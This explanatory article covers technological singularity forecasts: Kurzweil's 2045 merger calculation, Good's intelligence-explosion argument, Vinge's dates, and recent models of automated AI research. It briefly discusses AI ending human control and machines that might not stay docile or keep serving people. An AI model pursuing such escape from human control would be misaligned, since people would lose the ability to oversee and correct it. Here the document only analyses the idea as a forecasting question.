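# Technological singularity forecasts and the double-edged nature of powerful technologies

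## What a technological singularity is and who disagrees about it

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast to predict or follow. Some forecasters expect people to reach it by joining their minds to machines, and usually give 2045 as the date. Others expect artificial intelligence to reach it by itself, and much sooner. Sceptics think the growth that both forecasts rely on will level off.

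The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe a point in human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's, had helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam paraphrases the conversation, so either man may have chosen the word. Later writers added a date and intelligent machines, neither of which is in Ulam's sentence.

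In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above, and it has no value at zero. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the word, used it more loosely. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) pointed out that some regularity fails at a mathematical singularity, but nothing need become infinite there. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) compared the technological singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are large but finite and past which an outside observer can hardly see.

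So the borrowed word is a claim about foresight, and critics who reject it because nothing real can reach infinity are rejecting a view that almost nobody holds. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and found few if any adherents of infinite progress. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity.

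### Three meanings of one word

Most of those nine meanings fall into three groups. For each group, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean *accelerating change*. In this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades should bring more change than past ones did. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies will arrive.

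An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. The loop could also include people with brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer, who might use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces.

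Vinge uses "singularity" to mean an *event horizon*, the point at which minds smarter than ours exist and the future becomes strange in a fundamentally new way. The strong version of this view holds that the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being as smart as it is. For example, predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level.

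Only accelerating change implies a date. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), recounts how the historian Henry Adams derived one more than a century ago. Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, which might make Adams's date only a year early. But Altman described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is also accelerating change.

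The other two senses don't specify a year. An intelligence explosion is a claim about what follows once machines can do AI research well enough, and the event horizon is a limit on forecasting. Believers in an explosion have still named years, but they based them on separate estimates. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that some extrapolated trends in computer hardware, while others estimated when scientists could emulate a whole human brain.

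The three core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecaster is making predictions about a period that is unpredictable under the event horizon claim. He is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the old human pace after much faster minds have taken over the work. Anyone who accepts both Kurzweil's smooth curve and Good's feedback loop therefore needs to explain why the loop would leave the curve smooth.

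### Three growth curves

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a growth curve. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 might at first double about once a year.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time:

A(t) = 2^t

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In this example the date is year 30, when the bracket becomes zero:

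A(t) = 1 / (1 − t/30)^20

An S-curve, which mathematicians call logistic growth, starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000:

A(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 38 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,325 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 | 970 |
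| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 billion | 999 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | infinite | 1,000 |

For the first three years the columns differ by a few per cent, so an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell them apart. By year 15 the hyperbolic figure is about a thousand times the S-curve figure.

Each shape comes from a different kind of feedback. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the standard equation, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the present level raised to some power. A power of exactly one gives an exponential, and any higher power gives a hyperbola. The hyperbolic column uses a power of only 1.05. The S-curve multiplies the exponential's speed of growth by a factor that starts close to one and falls to zero at the ceiling.

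Ord uses a toy model from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, to explain how something could grow without limit in a finite time. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, each round of improvement takes some time, whether to train a model or to build a chip. Ord proves that there is no singularity unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gain per round. Even without a singularity, growth can still be faster than any exponential. Ord does not know of anyone in the field who believes the quantity will actually become infinite. The usual view is that growth may follow a hyperbola for a while, perhaps across a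 huge range of ability, before something stops it.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so steep as to look vertical, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves.

It is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential in advance. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data are very useful for estimating the growth rate but not the ceiling, because whatever limits growth has hardly begun to act. In the example above, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,000,000 changes the value in year 5 only from 31 to 32. If the limit has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, even endless perfect measurements below that point cannot show where the ceiling is.

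People who fit S-curves to early data tend to predict that the slowdown is about to begin. Sandberg and colleagues cite repeated failed forecasts that world oil production was about to peak. They also cite a July 2020 article that put the final worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million; about fourteen months later, the count was at least ten times as high. This poor record is a problem for the sceptics, who favour S-curves, but the same early data can't show whether exponential growth will continue either. To do better, a forecaster has to know something about what feeds the growth and what would run short.

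### The parties

Disputes about the singularity often depend on definitions. *Human-level AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Chalmers sets a lower bar, the intelligence of an average human, so two people who agree about what machines can do may still give different dates for its arrival if only one uses his definition. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the cleverest person and a mouse. *Merger* is the joining of human brains with machine intelligence, so that one mind runs partly on each.

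Fisher and Severini divide the debate into two camps. Transformationalists largely assume that AI could soon reach human level and remake society. Skeptics, a more mixed group, doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, depending on how much certainty its members claim. Kurzweil, who calls the singularity humanity's destiny, is a strong transformationalist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence is likely but not guaranteed, is a weak one. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but predict a different trajectory. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are not worth making or cannot be made at all.

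This classification sorts people by how much change they expect and how sure they are of it. It groups together two parties that disagree about who will become superintelligent. Those who expect merger, above all Kurzweil, think people will become superintelligent by joining their thinking to the machines'. Those who expect self-improving AI, following Good and Vinge, think machines can become superintelligent first. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) covers both views when it reduces the careful accounts to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, "artificial or posthuman". The third party expects growth to slow. Its best-known member, the forecaster Theodore Modis, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that nature has no exponentials, only S-curves.

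Modis and Kurzweil partly agree. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens. According to Fisher and Severini, he says that he and Modis differ over how long the levelling-off will take.

According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it there, over what span of time forecasts make sense, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. In their view, the answer to the third depends on how fast innovations multiply compared with the bottlenecks that hold them up. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates; if the two keep pace, it grows steadily; if innovations multiply faster and each makes the next one easier, the result is a singularity. They hold that none of the three questions can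 be settled by scientific proof, so the dispute is more philosophical than technical.

That is fair for forecasts that reach across centuries, but less so for the next few years, since researchers can measure whether computers are still getting cheaper and whether AI is speeding up AI research. Fisher and Severini also ask too much of the transformationalists when they treat continued exponential progress as necessary for expecting AGI. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises linearly while human intelligence stays constant. The machines still overtake humans, and the change looks sudden because people notice small differences in ability mainly near their own level. Progress along an S-curve would have the same result if it levelled off above the human range. Sceptics therefore need to show that growth will slow before machines overtake humans.

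### Why the forecasts raise the question of dual use

*Dual-use technology* serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Officials often use the term for goods with civilian and military uses, but the broader sense covers any harm, whoever causes it.

Three years before Ulam published the singularity remark, von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) described technological evolution as useful and constructive but also dangerous. Technology, he wrote, provides means of control that anyone can apply to any purpose, and the more useful a technique could be, the more it can also destabilise. In his example of climate control, the knowledge needed to break up a hurricane or soften a winter would also help a country wage war with the weather.

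Intelligence is the most general means there is, so a forecast of vastly more intelligence is also a forecast of vastly more power for its owners, or the machines themselves, to do whatever they are trying to do. Chalmers says the result could be a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or an end to the human race. A forecaster who expects the full benefits needs a further argument to dismiss the dangers, for instance that defences will improve faster than attacks, or that humans who have merged with machines will stay in charge.

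Powerful technologies are harder to manage when they develop quickly. Von Neumann thought that survival depended on whether people could adjust quickly enough, and he was somewhat hopeful because they had done so before. A singularity is by definition the point at which they can no longer keep up. People who expect no such point still face a smaller version of the problem, because von Neumann was writing about nuclear reactors, automatic control and the weather, none of which needed a superintelligence.

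## The forecast that people and machines will merge by 2045

The forecast that people and machines will merge comes mainly from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems who now works at Google. He set out the theory behind it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), used the theory to arrive at a date of 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He calculated the date from the cost of computing, so it depends on how fast, and for how long, computing keeps getting cheaper.

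### The law of accelerating returns

The *law of accelerating returns* is Kurzweil's claim that the pace of technological evolution rises exponentially because each generation of technology helps build the next one faster. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new ones on computers, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories built them with little human help.

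Kurzweil sees the same feedback in biological evolution and treats technology as a continuation of it. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. Once DNA could record the designs that had worked, evolution sped up, and the main animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years. People then took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread stone tools and fire, about a century to spread the printing press, and a few years to spread the World Wide Web.

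He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total is calculated by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. Both numbers are only illustrations, because there is no unit for measuring progress in general.

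Computing does have a unit, and there Kurzweil can be more exact. Kurzweil's model has two quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, because better computers are better research tools:

V = a × W

growth of W per year = b × V

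Together these make knowledge grow in proportion to how much of it there already is, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds a second feedback. Cheaper computing attracts more spending, and more spending puts more computers to work on research. If N is yearly spending on computing, the second line becomes:

growth of W per year = b × N × V

The percentage growth rate is now a × b × N, so it rises whenever spending does. If spending grows exponentially, the result is double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Unlike a hyperbola, a double exponential does not reach infinity at a finite date. The solution printed in the essay grows somewhat more slowly than these equations imply, but still faster than any ordinary exponential.

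The model leaves out the limits of any particular technology, although Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money, until they couldn't shrink them any further. By then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and they soon replaced tubes in computers. Kurzweil thinks that as a technology nears its limit, research money usually moves to possible successors, one of which is generally already used in some niche.

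A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Suppose each new technology levels off at ten times the ceiling of the last and reaches its halfway point ten years later. The total then rises about tenfold per decade, though the growth rate varies slightly as each technology takes over from the last. If new technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals, the total grows faster than exponentially.

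This only works if every successor has a higher ceiling and arrives on time, and one S-curve doesn't guarantee another. Kurzweil relies on history for this step, since by his count computing had already changed technologies four times. He also argues that technological evolution can't run out of the better tools and variety of new ideas it depends on. Critics say he has mistaken a long S-curve for an exponential.

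### The price-performance chart

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of *price-performance*, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. For the 2001 version, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, with prices adjusted for inflation. They fall into five groups:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
- machines built from relays, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
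- vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election victory for the broadcaster CBS
- transistor computers, which guided the first space launches
- computers built from integrated circuits, or chips

Moore's law, about the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last group.

The vertical axis of the chart is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Kurzweil's points curved upwards instead. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He fitted this formula:

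calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 it gives one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion per second.

The chart is good evidence against the suggestion that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chip companies meet a target because they have agreed to aim for it. The people who built relay computers weren't following the chip industry's road map. Kurzweil also found exponential improvement in technologies that have little to do with transistors. One is disk drives, which store data on magnetic surfaces, a different technical problem that different companies worked on. Another is DNA sequencing, where the cost per letter fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004.

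The chart in the 2024 book shows the best machines from 1939 to 2023. According to Kurzweil, a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. This is still very fast, but slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001. He also now describes the line as roughly straight, and the date of the singularity depends heavily on whether it bends upward.

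### The computing power of a brain

To turn the chart into dates, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he counted parts. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

For the 2005 book, he instead took parts of the brain whose work engineers had reproduced on a computer, noted how much computing that required, and scaled it up to the whole brain.

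The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the figures for the retina, part of which processes images before they leave the eye. This part detects edges and movements about ten million times per second. Moravec knew from building robot vision systems that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to match each detection, so matching this part of the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that part, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

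A simulation of how people locate sounds, by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, also led to an estimate of about 10^14. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, led to 10^15. To be cautious, Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 for matching what a brain can do. Copying a particular person, with all their memories, might require simulating every connection in detail, which he put at 10^19.

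Kurzweil takes the agreement between the estimates as a sign that they are about right. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the parts engineers understood first, none of which handles language or planning. But the forecast could still hold even if the estimates were far off.

### The 2045 calculation

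The calculation compares the computing power that the world's factories add each year with the combined power of all human brains. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from Kurzweil's book.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the new machines of a single year would perform:

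10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

For the human side, he rounded the population up to ten billion:

10^10 people × 10^16 = 10^26 calculations per second

Kurzweil forecast that in the early 2030s, the computers made each year would match the computing capacity of all living human brains. He did not count this as the singularity, because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly. He repeated the estimate for the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second.

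| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second added each year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Calculations per second of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New machines compared with all brains | equal | a billion times as powerful |

The billionfold figure is the reason he chose 2045.

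Only some of these inputs are measurements. Kurzweil had data on price-performance and spending up to about 2005, and the size of the population is well known. The brain's computing power is an estimate, and the future prices and spending in the table are projections. Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and AI Impacts can find no argument for it. If each year's computers already matched humanity's computing power in the early 2030s, that might well be disruptive enough. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold mark makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened.

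AI Impacts also points out that the sum should count all the machines in use, not just those built in a given year. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The sum also leaves out software, which is a more serious gap because a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right software.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change the forecast. If a brain does 100 times more computing than Kurzweil thought, machines need fewer than seven extra doublings to catch up. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that these would take about six years, and less time later in the century as the doublings sped up. In his 2005 book he estimated that a thousandfold error would delay the singularity by about eight years, and a billionfold error by about 21. At the sixteen-month doubling time he reported in 2024, a hundredfold error would add about nine years.

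The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings. If the early 2030s means 2032, reaching 10^26 by 2045 requires one doubling about every five months for thirteen years. Kurzweil added that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the early-2030s figure to 10^20. That would leave 20 doublings, or one about every eight months, which is close to the rate his 2001 formula gives for 2045.

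He had never measured a doubling time that short for the price-performance of computers. Without the speed-up, the same calculation gives much later dates for the billionfold mark:

| Doubling time after 2032 | Starting from 10^20 | Starting from 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2045 | 2052 |
| 12 months | 2052 | 2062 |
| 16 months | 2059 | 2072 |

The 2001 model predicts ever shorter doubling times only because spending on computing keeps growing. The 2045 calculation, however, holds spending at $1 trillion from 2030 onwards. In the model, flat spending would stop the doubling time from shrinking, even though the assumption looks cautious because higher spending would mean more machines. The date therefore depends mainly on extending the upward bend of the chart for another forty years.

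### Why human-level AI comes sixteen years earlier

Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He expects that a machine that passes will already be far better than people in most fields and will have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would reveal that it was a machine. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he also described the 2029 prediction as one about AGI, a computer that can do anything a human can do.

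The 2029 forecast is for one machine to match one person, which takes far less computing than surpassing all people combined. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain by about 2020, with help from specialised chips and idle computers. He allowed roughly another decade for the software.

Kurzweil expected engineers to get much of the software by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and working models of brain regions soon followed the scans. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. As AI Impacts notes, these trends show that understanding of the brain was growing quickly, but not that it would be complete by any particular year.

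By 2024 Kurzweil was giving much of the credit to deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. He describes it as recreating the powers of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain that he associates with abstract thought. He had therefore changed the expected route to the software but kept the same date. The new route fits his theory fairly well, because training a neural network takes a lot of computing, so cheaper computing helps to produce the software as well as the hardware.

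Kurzweil defines the singularity as a transformation of human capability, so he considers human-level AI only its precursor. He expects machines to pull ahead of people quickly after 2029 because they are faster than neurons, remember more accurately, and can copy what they learn. In 2001 he gave the example of his team's speech recognition work, in which they spent years training one computer to follow continuous speech. Any other computer could then load the result in seconds, whereas a person who learns French can't pass it on that way.

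Kurzweil also expects AI to redesign itself in ever shorter cycles, until people who have not enhanced their brains can no longer follow. This is very close to an intelligence explosion, but he spreads it over sixteen years. In his theory, machines have been helping to design better machines for decades, so the chart already includes their contribution and he has reason to expect a smooth curve. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection to extending old curves past the arrival of smarter minds, because a computer that helps human designers is different from one that replaces them.

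### How brains would connect to computers

Merging with machines would let human intelligence grow with the price-performance of computing. A biological brain has a fixed capacity, so people can keep up with machines only if a growing share of their thinking takes place in those machines.

Kurzweil proposes that people and machines will merge by means of nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Nobody has built one that could do this. In 2001 he expected the technology by about 2030 because computing was getting cheaper and devices were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade, and he assumed both trends would continue. In the 2005 book he lowered the shrinkage factor to four.

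People would swallow the nanobots or receive them by injection. Billions would travel through the capillaries of the brain and take up positions close to the neurons. They would communicate by radio with one another and with computers outside the body. Kurzweil describes several uses, each more ambitious than the last:

1. The nanobots scan the brain from inside, at a level of detail that scanners outside the skull can't reach.
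2. They block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and replace them with signals from a virtual world. When the person tries to move an arm, they intercept the command and move a virtual arm instead.
3. They create new connections, either between distant neurons or between neurons and simulated neurons in a computer. Part of the person's thinking then runs on the computer.

He could point to an experiment for the basic step, communication between electronics and neurons. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute had built "neuron transistors" that, without touching a nearby neuron, could detect it firing, make it fire or stop it from firing. They used the devices to control a living leech's movements from a computer.

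This shows that signals can pass in both directions, but not that a device as small as a blood cell could carry its own power supply, radio and computer, or that billions of them could stay in a brain safely. Kurzweil says the main remaining obstacles are size and cost, and he relies on the two trends to reduce both. He prefers nanobots to the surgical implants patients have today because a surgeon can place an implant in only a few locations, whereas nanobots could reach billions and leave on command.

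In the 2024 book, Kurzweil puts more weight on the neocortex. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect its upper layers to the cloud, where they will gain extra layers of simulated neurons. He thinks the layered structure of the neocortex makes abstract thought possible, so more layers should allow ideas that nobody can currently form. The electronic part would also be faster, running at several billion cycles per second against several hundred for neurons. He expects it to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part at first, and to extend people's minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Nanobots are still part of his forecast, according to PC Gamer's report of an interview he gave about the book.

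Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help design these connections. Machines would therefore be more capable than any person for some years after 2029, while few or no people had merged with them. He says AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor, but that describes the world after the connection exists. His forecast assumes that the machines would keep working for people in the meantime.

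### Whether the result would still be human

Kurzweil thinks that a civilisation made up mostly of machine intelligence would still be human, because the machines would grow out of human knowledge and be based partly on the human brain. This claim is about ancestry and leaves open whether such a civilisation would care about what people care about now. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that progress would get out of people's control. He expected unenhanced people to see the new intelligences as "transcendent servants", which would meet their needs using a trivial part of their powers.

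Merging with machines raises the question of whether someone would survive it as the same person. Kurzweil notes that the body constantly replaces its atoms, and he compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows around rocks, which lasts even though the water is always changing. If a person is a pattern, it shouldn't matter whether the pattern runs on neurons or electronics.

He then raises a problem for this view by imagining that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a perfect electronic copy. In the morning he learns that the copy works well, so nobody needs his old brain any more. The copy has his pattern, but he would not agree that it was him, because he would still be there.

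Now suppose surgeons replace his neurons with electronic ones a few at a time. After each operation he feels the same, and his friends agree that he is the same. By the end, an electronic brain has replaced his biological one, just as if someone had copied him and then destroyed the original. If copying and destroying would kill him, gradual replacement should kill him too. But the body also replaces its atoms gradually, and nobody thinks that kills people.

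Kurzweil did not claim to have solved this. Merging avoids the most alarming version of the problem, since the original brain stays where it is and nobody wakes up to find a rival, but it may only postpone the difficulty. If the electronic part of a mind has a million times the capacity of the biological part, losing the biological part would hardly change how the person thinks or behaves. The merged person would then be in much the same position as the one whose neurons the surgeons replaced.

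He also does not think science could settle whether the electronic part is conscious. Experiments can measure behaviour and brain activity, but in his view no objective test can detect experience itself. He expects people to accept such minds as conscious because they will be so convincing, and calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

### What Kurzweil says now

On the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026, Kurzweil kept both dates. He now requires AGI to perform at an expert level in thousands of fields and combine insights from different ones. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes his reply to Elon Musk's forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026. Kurzweil expected systems that would remind people of AGI by then, but said "we really won't be convinced in 2026". He thought 2027 or 2028 was possible.

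He still says that the 2045 singularity requires people to merge with AI, and that powerful AI outside the brain would not be enough. But his predictions of how much intelligence will increase have changed. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024 he predicted that people would extend their minds millions of times over, and in January 2026 he spoke of people becoming a thousand times more intelligent.

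The figures don't all measure the same thing, but the lower one is much easier to reach by 2045. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each. If new computers matched all human brains in 2032, as in the 2005 calculation, and intelligence kept pace with computing power, it would reach the thousandfold level in 2045 without any further speed-up.

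## The forecast that self-improving AI will reach superintelligence first

Kurzweil expects sixteen years to pass between human-level AI and the singularity, and expects people to connect their brains to the machines during that time. Other forecasters think AI will take over its own development at about the time it reaches human level, and will become superintelligent within months or a few years. That would leave very little time for people to merge with the machines, and this forecast doesn't depend on their doing so.

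### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

I. J. Good, who had been a codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that Ord quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, "however clever", in all intellectual activities. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
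2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at it than any person.
3. So it can design machines that are better still.
4. Those machines can do the same in turn. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

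If people can build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine could plausibly improve on its own design. It would fail only if its design were already close to the best possible.

The claim that repeated redesign leads to an explosion is harder to defend without knowing how much each redesign adds and how long it takes, which Good had no way to measure in 1965. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machines keep improving for ever, but never gain more than 20 points in total. If each redesign adds 10 per cent instead, there is no such ceiling, but the explosion could still be very slow if every redesign took twice as long as the last.

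Vernor Vinge added dates in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers "wake up" and become more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman mind.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
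- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge did not rule out a merger like Kurzweil's, since his interface route is close to one. But only one of his four routes has to succeed, and he expected the kind of runaway Good described whichever succeeded first. Three of the routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Mainly for that reason, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

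Vinge's essay opens by predicting that humans will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The AI researcher Marcus Hutter later used these lines as the epigraph of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). They predict two events, the creation of a superhuman mind and the end of human control, and Vinge's range of dates applies to the first.

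### The growth equation for AI software

Recent work tries to supply the numbers that Good lacked. A prominent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

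They concentrate on software because its feedback loop is short. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately. Their equation comes from economics, where it describes how research produces growth:

growth of A per year = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a system does with a given amount of computing.
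- E is effective research labour, the number of researchers that the workforce is equivalent to.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than that, for instance because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

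The equation is easier to follow after dividing both sides by A, which turns it into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, because the easy improvements have already been made. A company can keep up the pace only by hiring. But once AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. If engineers halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E rises in proportion to A. Each improvement then raises the growth rate through λ and lowers it through β.

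The returns parameter, r, compares the two:

r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour. If r is above 1, doubling the labour more than doubles the quality, which in turn more than doubles the labour, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so progress fades even though AI does all the research.

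Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When the software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the previous one.

If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.81, r drops below 1, to 0.80. The larger workforce now multiplies the growth rate by only 1.75, while the greater difficulty still divides it by 2.01. The growth rate therefore falls by 13 per cent, and the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer.

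Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the pace at which software improvements alone have recently been making training more efficient. The later doublings then take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 0.80 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 7.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Ninth | 13.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
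| All nine | 75 | 40.5 | 17 |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times better. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates, this takes 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r is 0.80, the same improvement takes more than six years.

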